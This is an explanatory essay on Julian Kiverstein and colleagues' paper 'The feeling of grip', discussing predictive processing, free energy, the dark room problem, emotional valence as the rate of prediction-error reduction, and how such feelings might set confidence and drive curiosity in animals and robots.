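# Julian Kiverstein on the feeling of grip, error dynamics and affective agency

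## Why an agent that avoids surprise would seek novelty

Julian Kiverstein is a philosopher of cognitive science in Amsterdam. Much of his work is about how theories that treat the brain as an organ of prediction could account for emotion and skilled action. He wrote *The feeling of grip* with Mark Miller, then at the University of Edinburgh, and Erik Rietveld, a colleague in Amsterdam. The paper appeared online in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in October 2017 and in print in 2019. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017) ask why humans and many other animals enjoy exploring and playing if living things act so as to avoid surprise. They propose that agents feel how fast they are reducing their prediction errors, and that this feeling adjusts their confidence and draws them towards things they can still learn.

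Much of the puzzle depends on words such as "surprise" and "expect", whose technical meanings in this field differ from their ordinary ones.

### Prediction error, surprise and free energy

Predictive processing is a group of theories according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself using prediction errors, the mismatches between what it predicts and what the senses deliver. In these theories, an agent's model is whatever in its brain and body generates the predictions. Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, gives the example of someone standing in a small shower cubicle with shampoo in their eyes and water that is far too hot. The bather's model predicts comfortable warmth, and the difference between that and the heat they feel is prediction error.

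"Surprise" measures how improbable a sensory state is under the agent's model. It equals −ln p(o | m), where o is what the agent senses and m is the model, so a near-certain observation scores close to zero and an improbable one scores high. A human body temperature of 37 °C has low surprise, and one of 10 °C has high surprise. This measure need not match how surprised anyone feels. Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, recounts the philosopher Andy Clark's example of a magician smuggling an elephant on stage. The elephant's appearance is not so improbable at a magic show, but the audience may still be astonished.

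An agent cannot usually calculate its surprise, because it would have to take account of every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate free energy, which is never smaller than surprise and so serves as an upper bound:

F = D[ q(w) ‖ p(w | o, m) ] − ln p(o | m)

w stands for the states of the world that might have caused the observation, and q(w) is the agent's current guess about them. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that guess is from the correct probabilities given the observation. D is never negative, so F cannot be lower than the surprise in the second term. Under simplifying assumptions, free energy reduces to prediction error, and many authors use the two names almost interchangeably.

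The bather can lower F by guessing better. Concluding "this water is scalding" shrinks D but leaves the second term, and the pain, unchanged. Bruineberg points out that perception only tightens the bound, and that reducing the surprise itself takes action. Acting to bring about the sensory states one expects is called active inference. Bruineberg compares the brain to a "crooked scientist". An honest scientist would accept that the water is too hot, since every test confirms it, but the bather keeps the hypothesis "I am comfortably warm" and turns the tap until it is true.

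So in active inference, "expecting" a state comes close to wanting it. In reinforcement learning, the standard approach to modelling goal-directed behaviour, an agent works out how to collect the most reward, whereas in active inference the rewarding states are the ones the agent expects to occupy. This idea is simple, but it makes curiosity hard to explain.

### Policies, precision and grip

The bather could do several things, such as jump back or feel for the tap and turn it. A policy is a sequence of actions that an agent could follow. Its score is its expected free energy, which combines how well the policy should satisfy the agent's preferences with how much the agent should learn from it. A lower score is better. In Bruineberg's example, the half-blind bather touches the wall to get oriented and then reaches for the tap. Touching the wall is an epistemic action, one that reduces uncertainty,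 though it doesn't cool the water. Turning the tap is a pragmatic action, one that leads directly to the states the agent expects.

Precision is the estimated reliability of a prediction, an error signal or a policy, and it determines how much influence each has. When a bather has shampoo in their eyes, what they see is unreliable, so visual errors should have much less influence than errors from the skin. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of walking home along a busy street. The crowd's movements are extremely hard to predict in detail, yet the walker barely notices them until somebody nearby falls over and seems to need help.

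The remaining terms come from ecological psychology and phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. An affordance is a possibility for action that the environment offers to an agent with the right skills. For example, a tap affords turning to a creature with hands. Only some affordances matter at a given moment. Bruineberg and Rietveld (2014), in *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances*, describe a rabbit for which a carrot invites eating until there is a sound in the bushes, and then the burrow invites hiding. Grip is an agent's degree of attunement to the affordances that matter in its situation. The idea goes back to the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that each picture in a gallery has a best viewing distance, close enough to see the details but far enough away to see the whole. Skilled people tend to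 move towards the better position without setting themselves a goal.

Kiverstein and his co-authors connect this with the mathematics by treating free energy as a lack of attunement between an agent and its surroundings. On this reading, improving one's grip and reducing free energy are the same process. The equations do not require this reading, and Bruineberg, who defends it, thinks a neutral presentation of predictive processing is unlikely to settle such philosophical questions.

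### The dark room problem

Critics of the whole approach have objected that if agents acted to avoid surprise, they would seem to do best by finding a dark, empty room and staying there, which animals do not do. Nothing happens in such a room, so an agent that had learned what it was like would hardly ever make an error.

In *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss the objection in the form of a conversation. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the free energy principle, replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. A dark room minimises H(s), the average unpredictability of the sensory signal taken by itself, but agents minimise H(s | m), the average surprise given the model they embody. An agent whose model predicts rich surroundings will find the dark room surprising and leave, just as a football fan would be surprised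 to find the ground empty. Animals that evolved to live in caves do not find darkness surprising.

Kiverstein and colleagues explain the reply in terms of the body's needs. Living creatures expect to stay warm, fed and healthy, and a dark room would soon cause dehydration and low blood sugar, which are highly surprising states for a body. Friston, Thornton and Clark argue from models in general and do not mention hunger or thirst. The bodily version is closer to that of Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, who in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) include an innate aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar among an agent's prior beliefs.

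The reply answers the objection as stated but raises another problem. In the same conversation Chris Thornton, speaking as an information theorist, imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, all of which minimise surprise but assign probabilities in different ways. A pink blob appears. One robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges, another does nothing, a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees. If any behaviour counts as avoiding surprise under some model, the principle by itself predicts very little. Friston answers that natural selection, or a designer, would favour the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark accepts much of this but still finds the account "a little bit too accommodating", because so much of the explanation depends on how creatures came by their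 particular expectations.

Eight years later, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied to a new version of the problem in *Controlled optimism*. One response in that exchange was that agents leave the room because they optimistically expect to find information and other good things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) contains the objection that an agent that sought out the dark would be "optimistic" in the same sense, since it too would be expecting its characteristic states.

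Kiverstein and his co-authors regard the dark room as something of a distraction. They accept the standard reply to it but think the harder problem remains unsolved. A need for food and water explains why an animal leaves the room, but not why a well-fed animal goes on to play, or why people travel to places they know nothing about. If expected states are the valuable ones and exploration tends to lead to unexpected ones, exploration should be aversive, yet it is often pleasurable. Schwartenbeck and colleagues had already made the same distinction between explaining why agents avoid barren environments and explaining why they actively seek new states.

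Adding an expectation of novelty to the model would not explain which novelties attract a curious animal or when it has had enough of them. A defender could extend the standard reply by saying that curious animals expect novelty, but a modeller can always add such an expectation by hand, as Bruineberg remarks about the shower.

### Exploring in order to reduce uncertainty

Active inference theorists already had a better answer than that when Kiverstein and his co-authors wrote. Agents take future surprise into account when they choose policies, and an agent that explores now may face less surprise later.

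In an early version, Schwartenbeck and colleagues define the value of a policy π by how closely its likely outcomes match the outcomes that the agent prefers, and show that this value splits into two parts:

value of π = H[ P(outcomes | π) ] + Σ P(outcome | π) · ln P(outcome | m)

A policy's score is the entropy of its outcomes plus their expected utility. Entropy grows as the policy leaves more outcomes open, and expected utility grows as it makes preferred outcomes more likely. Suppose a mouse can go to the left or right arm of a maze and prefers them equally, at 0.5 each. Always going left scores 0 − 0.69 = −0.69, while a policy that leads to either arm with equal chance scores higher, at 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If the mouse instead prefers the left arm at 0.9 to 0.1, always going left is better, scoring about −0.11 against −0.51 for the even mixture. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that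 people like variety in chocolate bars more than in cars because chocolate bars differ little in utility.

However, an agent can vary its behavior without being curious. A mouse could keep visiting both arms of a maze without learning anything. Later versions of the theory therefore explicitly score policies on the information they are expected to yield, as well as on reaching preferred states.

Kiverstein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse in a maze that does not know where the reward or the dangers are. It has no good reason yet to commit to one path, so it should explore. Researchers have simulated a simple case of this with the T-maze task. As *Generalised free energy and active inference* (2019) describes it, the reward is in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in a third arm indicates which. Visiting the cue provides no reward. *Making the Environment an Informative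 Place* (2019) compares agents on a task of this kind. Those that do not represent their own uncertainty go straight to one of the two possible reward sites and, at least in the early trials, miss the reward half the time. An agent that represents its uncertainty visits the cue first and then collects the reward on most trials. It stops visiting the cue once repeated trials have made the maze familiar.

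This result is an advance on the reply to the dark room problem. The simulated agent explores when there is something to find out and stops when there is not, without a built-in general preference for novelty. Its exploration still serves the reward, though, so the T-maze is a better model of looking for one's keys than of play.

Precision then determines how firmly the agent commits to a policy. Schwartenbeck and colleagues liken the precision of policies to the sensitivity parameter in a standard choice rule, under which the probability of choosing a policy is proportional to exp(−γG), where G is its expected free energy and γ is the precision. If two policies differ in G by 1, the agent picks the one with the lower G about 52 per cent of the time at γ = 0.1 and more than 99 per cent of the time at γ = 5. Precision rises when actions turn out as predicted and falls when they bring surprises.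 A mouse whose usual route stops leading to food should therefore lose confidence in it and try others.

Exploration can also involve high precision, so high precision doesn't always mean sticking to habit. Kiverstein and colleagues add in a footnote that precision goes up when there is a clear sequence of actions for removing an uncertainty, an opportunity they call an epistemic affordance. For example, a shopper who cannot judge the colour of a garment under artificial light can ask to take it outside, and may do so with complete confidence. The mouse that knows where the cue is resembles this shopper, while the exploring of a mouse with no idea where to look will be closer to trial and error.

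### Two questions left open

Kiverstein and his co-authors admire this account and build on it, but they find two gaps in it.

Friston's group suggests that an agent should feel good when it recognises an opportunity to reduce uncertainty, because it expects to follow policies that do so and it values the states it expects. One objection from Kiverstein and his co-authors is that this doesn't explain why a novel experience that reduces uncertainty should feel good at all. They give the example of visiting a new culture, where enjoyment helps keep people exploring when they could have stayed with what they know. The T-maze simulations partly support the objection, since the agent goes to the cue because of a score, and feelings play no part in the explanation of its behaviour. That might not matter to a modeller who only wanted to predict choices, but it matters if pleasure helps motivate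 exploration in animals like us, as Kiverstein and his co-authors believe.

The other gap concerns precision, the agent's confidence in its policies. The account requires this confidence to be about right, since too much would keep the mouse on a path that no longer leads anywhere and too little would have it wandering about a maze it already knows. Friston's group holds that agents arrive at good estimates of precision simply by minimising free energy, and shows that the simulated estimates change over time much as activity in the brain's dopamine system does. Kiverstein and his co-authors accept dopamine as a candidate mechanism, but they still want to know how an agent sets precision in a particular context, while it is acting. The bather groping along the wall has to keep trusting the search for the tap or give it up and jump clear of the water, and needs some basis for deciding.

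## How a change in prediction error could be felt as good or bad

Kiverstein and colleagues try to answer both questions using the speed at which prediction error falls. They borrow the idea that this speed is related to pleasure from earlier work on emotion. They keep that link but change the account of what has a positive or negative character.

### Valence as a slope

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence, the positive or negative character of an emotion, as the negative rate of change of free energy:

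valence at time t = −F′(t)

F′(t) is the slope of free energy at time t. Valence is positive when this slope is negative, meaning that free energy is falling, and negative when free energy is rising. So the bather who has found the tap should start to feel better while the water is still too hot, because the error is already shrinking. In support, Joffily and Coricelli cite the observation that people become miserable, rather than returning to a neutral state, when they lose a satisfaction they were used to.

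Under this definition, valence is neutral whenever free energy stays constant, whether it is high or low. This is awkward because a toothache that kept free energy steadily high would have neutral valence.

To explain particular emotions as well as valence, Joffily and Coricelli add the second derivative, F″, which is positive when the slope, F′, is increasing and negative when it is decreasing. They compare F′ to velocity and F″ to acceleration.

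| Emotion | F′ | F″ | Course of free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | negative | negative | falling faster and faster |
| Happiness | negative | positive | falling more and more slowly |
| Fear | positive | positive | rising faster and faster |
| Unhappiness | positive | negative | rising more and more slowly |
| Relief | just below zero | negative | has just turned from rising to falling |
| Disappointment | just above zero | positive | has just turned from falling to rising |

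Suppose free energy at successive moments is 10, 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1. The agent feels hope while the falls get bigger and happiness while they get smaller. Free energy then climbs back through 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10. The agent feels disappointment when it starts to rise, fear while the rises get bigger and unhappiness while they get smaller. If free energy then drops back to 9, the agent feels relief.

The labels depart from the usual way of telling these emotions apart, which relies on how certain a person is. In Joffily and Coricelli's example, Lucia is waiting at a station. She hopes her train is on time while she is unsure, and is happy once she knows it is. Their definitions leave certainty out, so they checked whether the emotions would still differ in it. In 100 runs of a simulation in which an agent learned the odds of a slot machine, the agent's uncertainty was higher on average after hope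 or fear than after happiness or unhappiness (0.68 against 0.58 while the odds were stable, and 1.07 against 0.69 while they kept switching). This makes the labels less arbitrary, but the result comes from a simulated agent and is not evidence that free energy falls faster and faster in a person who hopes.

People often have mixed feelings, and Joffily and Coricelli allow for this by giving the agent's model several levels. Lower levels predict sensory detail and higher ones predict more abstract things, and each level has its own free energy and so its own valence. When an old friend who lives far away turns up at the door, the visit violates expectations about where the friend is, which is unpleasant at that level, but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones. A reckless cyclist who rides straight at a pedestrian confirms what the pedestrian predicts about moving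 bodies but violates the expectation of being safe in the street.

With enough levels, however, a theorist could nearly always find one at which error was falling when somebody felt good. A similar problem arose with the four robots in the football stadium, whose behaviour could all count as avoiding surprise. Joffily and Coricelli acknowledge the problem and reply that anyone testing the theory must first choose a particular model. They suggest that other researchers estimate free energy from a model fitted to an experimental task, or record error signals in the brain, and compare the slope with what people report feeling.

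### Progress compared with expected progress

Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, likewise holds that valence is the change in prediction error over time, with no further step in which the brain evaluates that change. He notes, however, that somebody walking down the street reduces small errors with every step but feels almost nothing. Following the psychologists Carver and Scheier, he suggests that people learn what rate of progress to expect from an activity and have strong feelings only when the actual rate differs from it. *Feelings as Evaluative Indicators* similarly argues that overcoming a minor obstacle as predicted isn't thrilling, whereas progress that speeds up or slows down unexpectedly can produce vivid feelings.

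This would explain some differences between people. Someone who always expects to progress very quickly will often be dissatisfied, even if their progress is fast. It would also explain why pleasures fade, since expectations rise to match success.

There is little experimental support for this. Van de Cruys cites research on the Stroop task, in which people have to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" when the ink may be green. Mismatched words are mildly unpleasant, judging by how quickly people respond to negative words or pictures straight afterwards. But people show more positive affect after solving a mismatched item than after solving an easy one. That fits the idea that removing an error feels good, and that removing a larger error can feel better. It doesn't show that the speed of the reduction matters, because people may just be pleased to have managed something harder. *Investigating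 the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* notes that researchers have proposed many hypotheses about how reward computations determine valence, but that the exact relationship remains unclear.

### Feeling as readiness to act

Kiverstein and colleagues accept that valence has to do with unexpected rates of error reduction. But whereas Joffily and Coricelli and Van de Cruys treat it as a property of emotional experiences, they think it is a property of affordances. An apple on the desk entices a hungry person, and so has positive valence. If they bite into it and find it rotten, it starts to repel them. The valence depends on how the apple and the person are related at the time, so it doesn't belong to either alone.

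For Kiverstein and colleagues, the agent feels this valence as action readiness, a notion they take from the emotion psychologist Nico Frijda. Action readiness is a bodily preparation to act on an affordance, and it is both affective and behavioural. On this view, being drawn to the apple already involves getting ready to reach for it, rather than first having a pleasant sensation and then deciding what to do. They quote Frijda's description of emotional feeling as awareness "not merely of the body striving, but the body striving in the world".

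Van de Cruys reverses this order, with changes in prediction error causing the emotion, which then produces a tendency to act, among other things. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that action readiness emerges within a few hundred milliseconds of an event. This is some reason to doubt that readiness always follows a fully formed emotion, but readiness could arise early and still be a cause or an effect of the feeling rather than the feeling itself.

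Their aim is also narrower than the 2013 paper's. In a footnote they set aside full emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger, and say they are interested in the many ways brain and body change as people deal with what matters to them. These changes often stay in the background. An anxious person may notice the anxiety, or may just find the situation worrying.

Kiverstein and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of valence. Local valence is the pull or push of a single affordance, such as the apple. Global valence concerns the whole situation, and is what people report when asked how things are going. Only global valence depends on how fast error is falling. In one of their examples, a person with a broken leg on crutches still gets where they want to go, but far more slowly than they are used to, and finds this frustrating. An apple on the kitchen table could still look inviting to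 them. By contrast, someone learning a language who finds it easy to chat with a stranger is making faster progress than they expected.

The distinction allows for mixed feelings without dividing the agent's model into levels, but it gives no measure of local valence. In the paper on grip, the rate of error reduction explains how the whole situation feels, but not why one thing in it attracts more than another. Hunger clearly has something to do with the apple's appeal, and Kiverstein's later papers introduce desire at this point in the account.

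Global valence raises a further problem because it seems to require adding up errors from very different activities. Van de Cruys repeats a warning from robotics that a robot rewarded for any drop in error could earn a large reward by turning from a leaf blowing in the wind, which it can hardly predict, to a white wall, which it can predict perfectly. He concludes that the brain should compare errors only within one kind of activity. If global valence pools errors from all activities, staring at a wall after a difficult conversation should feel very good, which is the dark room problem again. Kiverstein and colleagues could reply that people already expect errors to drop when they turn to a wall, so the drop is no faster than expected. This works only if feelings depend on expected rates, and their paper is inconsistent about whether they do.

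### Three ways to measure progress

Kiverstein and colleagues describe what feels good in three ways. In the abstract, they link positive experiences to a decrease in prediction error and negative ones to an increase. To explain why novelty can be pleasant, they write that reducing error faster than expected feels good. Later, when discussing why rats explore, they say that exploration feels good where error reduction accelerates most.

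These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose an agent expects its error to fall by 3 at each step, but it falls by only 2, from 10 to 8 to 6 to 4.

| Measure | Comparison | How the agent should feel |
|---|---|---|
| Error is falling | 2 against 0 | good |
| Error is falling faster than expected | 2 against 3 | bad |
| The fall is accelerating | 2 against the previous 2 | neutral |

All three measures compare the latest fall in prediction error with a baseline. The baseline is zero in the first row, the fall the agent expected in the second and the previous fall in the third. If the agent expected no fall, the first two measures would agree. If it always expected the next fall to match the previous one, "faster than expected" and "accelerating" would be the same.

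The example of the crutches favours expected progress as the baseline. A person who hobbles across the kitchen reduces their error, so they would enjoy it if any reduction felt good. If only acceleration mattered, they would feel bad while slowing down and indifferent once they settled into a steady hobble. But their progress is poor at every step compared with the pace they were used to. Their frustration should then last until they get used to the crutches and expect less, which seems about right.

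The boring symphony is harder to explain. Kiverstein and colleagues imagine a listener stuck in a concert hall, restless and wanting to leave. The music may be so simple that their existing skills handle it easily, or so complex that they can get no grip on it. In the simple case, error is low and stays low. The listener makes no progress, but this should feel bad only to someone who expected progress. Kiverstein and colleagues say that the listener aims to keep improving their grip, and Van de Cruys suggests that agents may come to expect a rate of error reduction above zero. A theorist can stipulate this expectation, like an expectation of novelty. It also has to be absent or weaker in people who happily replay music they know by heart. Van de Cruys partly answers this for children who want the same bedtime story again and again, by suggesting that they may still be learning its sound and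 structure long after they know the plot.

The choice of measure also affects what the names of emotions mean. For Joffily and Coricelli (2013), an agent is happy when free energy is falling more and more slowly. Kiverstein and colleagues describe happiness as a response to error falling faster than expected. Suppose an agent expects its error to fall by 6 at each step, but the error runs 20, 15, 11, 8. The agent is happy by the 2013 definition, because the falls are getting smaller, but disappointed on the later description, because every fall is smaller than expected. Kiverstein and colleagues attribute their version to both Joffily and Coricelli and Van de Cruys, but it is much closer to Van de Cruys, since the 2013 formula has no term for an expected rate.

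### Feelings as inferences about the body

Other predictive theorists begin with interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state through signals from organs such as the heart, lungs and stomach. They think feelings arise as the brain predicts these signals and infers their causes, much as it infers the causes of what the eyes detect. Recent versions emphasise how the brain controls the body by predicting what it will need and adjusting it in advance, for instance by raising the heart rate at the sight of a bear.

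Some experiments suggest that bodily signals influence feelings about apparently unrelated things. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, describe a memory test in which researchers made participants' seats vibrate, too faintly to notice, just as an item appeared. The vibration made people more likely to say they had seen the item before, whether they had or not. In another study, unseen images meant to provoke disgust changed how confident people were in their judgements about moving patterns.

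A racing heart can accompany terror or delight, so a theory of valence has to say what makes one bad and the other good. Van de Cruys argues that emotion depends on how well the brain's predictions are doing over time, and that these predictions need not be about the body. This makes it easier to explain why people enjoy abstract art or jokes, which have no obvious connection with regulating blood pressure or temperature. Kiverstein and colleagues agree that error over time is important but give the body a larger role, because action readiness is a bodily state. They add that the agent's bodily feelings are mainly about its situation, so a person drawn to an apple attends to the apple and not to their arm.

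Fernández Velasco and Loev think the two kinds of theory are compatible. In their synthesis, the brain uses changes in the body as cues to predict how error will change, and felt valence is the expected rate of error reduction. They illustrate this with the sentence "The haystack was important because the cloth ripped." The sentence baffles most readers, and on this account they feel bad because they expect their errors to grow. When they get the hint "parachute", the sentence suddenly makes sense, the prediction reverses and they feel the pleasure of understanding.

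Some physiological evidence suggests that things that are easy to process produce pleasure. When people read three words associated with a fourth, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam" for "sea", the muscle used in smiling becomes more active and the one used in frowning less so. Fernández Velasco and Loev interpret this ease as a sign that prediction error will fall quickly. The muscle activity shows only that people found the related words more pleasant, so the link between ease and an expected rate of error reduction is theoretical.

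This synthesis also treats the expected rate of change in error differently. Kiverstein and colleagues usually use it as the standard against which the agent measures its progress, but Fernández Velasco and Loev identify it with valence. On their view, the agent that expected its error to fall by 3 at each step should feel good as long as it expects any fall, although it should feel bad if valence depends on beating expectations. The person on crutches is a problem for this view, because they expect to reach the other side of the kitchen and are still frustrated. To explain the frustration, Fernández Velasco and Loev would have to find some other error that the person expects to grow.

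### Why it should feel like anything

The proposal from Kiverstein and colleagues improves on the account from Friston's group in one respect. If pleasure goes with unexpectedly fast progress, a traveller in an unfamiliar culture has many chances to feel it because there is so much to learn, while at home there is little left to improve on. This explains why novelty can be more pleasant than familiar comforts, provided that fast progress is pleasant in the first place. But one can still ask why fast progress should feel good, or feel like anything, just as Kiverstein and colleagues asked about reducing uncertainty.

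The same question arises for the other theories. Joffily and Coricelli say that their simulated agent can "experience basic forms of emotion", but their simulation shows only that its free energy rises and falls in the patterns they label as emotions. They add that an agent can have valence without representing it. Van de Cruys calls emotions the qualitative experience of information about changing uncertainty, but does not explain how that information comes to be experienced.

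Fernández Velasco and Loev come closest to an argument. According to many predictive theorists, people experience the brain's predictions and not its errors. When you look at a face, for example, you see the face your brain predicts and never experience the errors that corrected the prediction. If these theorists are right, people could feel a predicted rate of error reduction but not the rate itself, which is a good reason to prefer an expected rate to an actual one. But this doesn't explain why this particular prediction is conscious, since the brain also predicts the position of muscles and the state of internal organs, mostly without anyone noticing.

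Action readiness doesn't seem enough to explain how a change in prediction error could be felt as good or bad, although being pulled towards something sounds like a feeling. Kiverstein and colleagues write that these tendencies to move "can also be consciously felt" as pleasant or unpleasant, which implies that they need not be. For example, someone absorbed in a book can begin to reach for an apple without feeling any pull towards it.

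## How the feeling adjusts confidence and guides exploration

Kiverstein and colleagues use the feeling to explain how an agent sets precision while it is acting. An agent that can feel its errors falling too slowly can use that feeling to decide how far to trust what it is doing.

Kiverstein and colleagues illustrate how the feeling adjusts confidence with a difficult day at work, when many problems come up and the person fails to solve them. Skilled people expect to deal with problems at a certain pace. They feel frustrated when errors fall more slowly than that, and the frustration should lower their confidence in their current policy and move them to try something else. On a good day, just as many unexpected things may happen, but the person handles them well, feels good and has reason to carry on.

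A confident agent doesn't always act from habit, so carrying on with its policy can mean continuing to explore. The same pleasure can therefore strengthen its commitment to that policy and draw it towards novelty.

The loop works only in people who notice these feelings. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that those who don't may become overconfident and miss changes around them, or become underconfident and feel dissatisfied with a policy that is working.

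### What a loss of confidence changes

Suppose a worker's usual method has an expected free energy of 1 and an alternative has one of 2. Under the exp(−γG) choice rule, the worker's choices depend on precision, γ, as follows.

| Precision | Usual method | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

If frustration lowers precision from 4 to 0.5, the worker tries the alternative nearly 40 per cent of the time, up from about 2 per cent. But lowering precision, even to zero, never makes the alternative more likely than the usual method unless the scores also change. If repeated failure raises the score of the usual method from 1 to 3, a worker with a precision of 4 will choose the alternative 98 per cent of the time, but one with a precision of 0.5 only 62 per cent.

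So an agent needs low confidence to try things out, but it needs a new score and high confidence to switch firmly to a better method. Kiverstein and colleagues allow that rising error can lead to either response, and say in a footnote that what the agent does next depends on the precision of its policies. The example suggests that it also depends on the scores, which a bad feeling about how things are going does not provide.

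A related difficulty is that the feeling is global. Kiverstein and colleagues describe someone who persists with an important activity but makes slow progress because they are neglecting another pressing need. They think the feeling would prompt this person to reorder their priorities. It could alert them that something was wrong, but if the neglected need was food, they would still have to work out that they were hungry.

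### Two agents watching a slot machine

Kiverstein and colleagues present the use of error dynamics to set precision as one of the main new ideas in their paper, and add that, to their knowledge, earlier work linking error dynamics to valence had not recognised the possibility. This is only partly right. Joffily and Coricelli had already made valence adjust an agent's uncertainty about its estimates, and uncertainty is the inverse of precision. Their rule multiplies the old uncertainty by a factor that depends on how free energy has just changed:

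new uncertainty = old uncertainty × exp(λ × change in free energy − τ)

λ is the agent's sensitivity to valence. τ is its mood, which has the same effect whatever has just happened, and a negative τ adds uncertainty. With λ at 0.8 and τ at −0.13, a rise in free energy of 0.5 multiplies uncertainty by about 1.7, and a fall of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.76. An uncertain agent revises its estimate further after the same error, so negative valence makes the agent learn faster and positive valence makes it learn more slowly.

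Joffily and Coricelli compared this agent with one that had no valence but explicitly estimated how changeable its surroundings were. Both observed 320 outcomes from a slot machine that paid $1 or nothing. The chance of a payout was 0.5 for the first 100 outcomes, then alternated between 0.9 and 0.1 every 20 outcomes, before the first 100 outcomes repeated in the same order.

With λ and τ both at zero, the valence agent settled on an estimate of 0.5 and did not respond when the odds began to swing. With τ at −0.13 and λ still at zero, it followed the swings much as the rival model did. When Joffily and Coricelli raised λ to 0.8, it reacted faster and its estimates came closer to the true odds. It also steadied again in the last stage, whereas the rival model was less stable there than in the first. The valence agent had two hidden states and two parameters, while the rival model had three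 of each.

The simulation shows that an agent can adapt to a changing world by using valence, without a separate estimate of how changeable the world is. But much of this adaptation came from a constant low mood, and mood in this model does not depend on the rate at which free energy changes. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld later wrote that the valence agent could outperform the other agent when the odds began to fluctuate. Joffily and Coricelli, however, do not compare the two agents' accuracy, and when they say the agent became "even more reactive", they are comparing it with its own earlier version.

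The agents also made no choices. They watched the machine and estimated its odds, so the simulation concerns confidence in beliefs about the world. The extension to confidence in policies comes from Kiverstein and colleagues. They treat losing confidence in one's policies as equivalent to giving prediction errors more weight. But a gambler could give errors more weight without losing that confidence, by learning very fast from each result and still always playing the machine that currently looked best.

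*Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp, Smith and colleagues, 2021) presents a later model that includes choice. Its simulated agent estimates the precision of its own model of action, which the paper calls subjective fitness, and infers from this whether its state is positive or negative. Changes in the estimate produce a quantity called affective charge, which is positive when the agent gains confidence in its model and negative when it loses confidence. Affective charge adds a sign that the size of a prediction error lacks, because an unexpected gain and an unexpected loss can be equally far from what an agent predicted.

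Hesp and colleagues tested the agent in a T-maze, where it had to learn which context it was in and then cope when they reversed the context. Keeping a running estimate of its valence let the agent adjust its confidence before new outcomes made this necessary. They call this a first step, to be followed by fitting the model to behaviour and brain activity.

The 2021 model supports the idea that valence and confidence in action are closely connected, but it connects them in a different order. For Kiverstein and colleagues, an agent feels its rate of progress and adjusts its confidence accordingly. In the 2021 model, the agent infers its valence from its confidence, and this valence then influences its later confidence. Valence in this model works more like a memory of how well things have been going than a separate source of evidence.

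Neither simulation requires the agent to feel anything. Jiang and Luo (2025) argue in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing* that computing prediction errors cannot by itself explain the evaluative quality of emotional experience, and that an explanation must also include value judgements.

### Tasks just above one's skill

An agent that follows its feelings of progress should avoid both tasks it has mastered and tasks that are far too hard, just as the bored concert-goer wants to escape music that is too simple or too complex. Kiverstein and colleagues imagine a learner who signs up for a one-hour swimming lesson and finds a large class where most people can already do the breaststroke. Every exercise is too difficult, and the teacher has no time to help. The learner feels out of place, wants to leave, and would do better in a class for beginners.

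That seems sensible in this case, but early progress can be misleading. Beginners on the violin may improve very little for weeks and then improve quickly. If they judged by the first hour, they would give up an activity from which they could learn a great deal. Whether the feeling leads people to continue or quit therefore depends on the period over which it tracks progress.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and other roboticists have built the same preference into robots by giving them an internal reward for reducing their prediction errors. The made-up figures below show how such a robot would choose between three activities.

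| Activity | Average error over three sessions | Latest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Random and unlearnable | 9, 9, 9 | 0 |
| Slightly too hard | 8, 6, 4 | 2 |

A robot that sought the least error would stay with the first activity, as in the dark room problem. One that sought the most error would get stuck on the second, trying to predict noise. A robot rewarded for progress picks the third and leaves it once its errors stop falling. Oudeyer and his colleagues call such opportunities "progress niches". They point out that these niches depend on the robot's body and history as well as its environment, and disappear as the robot learns. The robots therefore move from simple skills to more complex ones without anybody writing a curriculum.

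Kiverstein and colleagues report that these robots learn efficiently and develop in a way that resembles how infants learn to control their movements. The robots show that tracking progress is a good way to organise learning, but they are weaker evidence about infants, since different mechanisms could produce similar stages of development. Their reward also steers them directly towards an activity, whereas in the account of grip the feeling works partly by changing the agent's confidence.

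Kiverstein and colleagues also draw on experiments with animals and children. Dember and colleagues (1957) found that rats favoured parts of a maze with slightly more complex decoration than the parts they had frequented before. Kidd and colleagues (2012) showed infants sequences of events and found that they were most likely to look away when a sequence was either very predictable or very unpredictable. In their paper on grip, Kiverstein and colleagues call these infants newborns, but they were seven to eight months old, as the same three authors correctly say in their later paper. The difference matters because infants of that age have had months to learn what to expect.

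Both studies provide evidence of a preference for moderate complexity. The rats' preference seems to have shifted with experience, which fits the idea that they were looking for something to learn. However, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne had a simpler explanation, that animals seek stimuli slightly more complex than those they are used to. As Kiverstein and colleagues describe them, neither study measured how fast the rats or infants were learning, and we can't tell from a rat's route or an infant's gaze whether exploring felt good.

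A biased coin could separate the two explanations. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time always remains neither fully predictable nor fully random. If people prefer moderate complexity, they should keep watching it, but if they prefer making progress, they should lose interest soon after learning the bias. An experimenter could also ask people how they feel as they watch, to check whether their pleasure fades as their learning slows.

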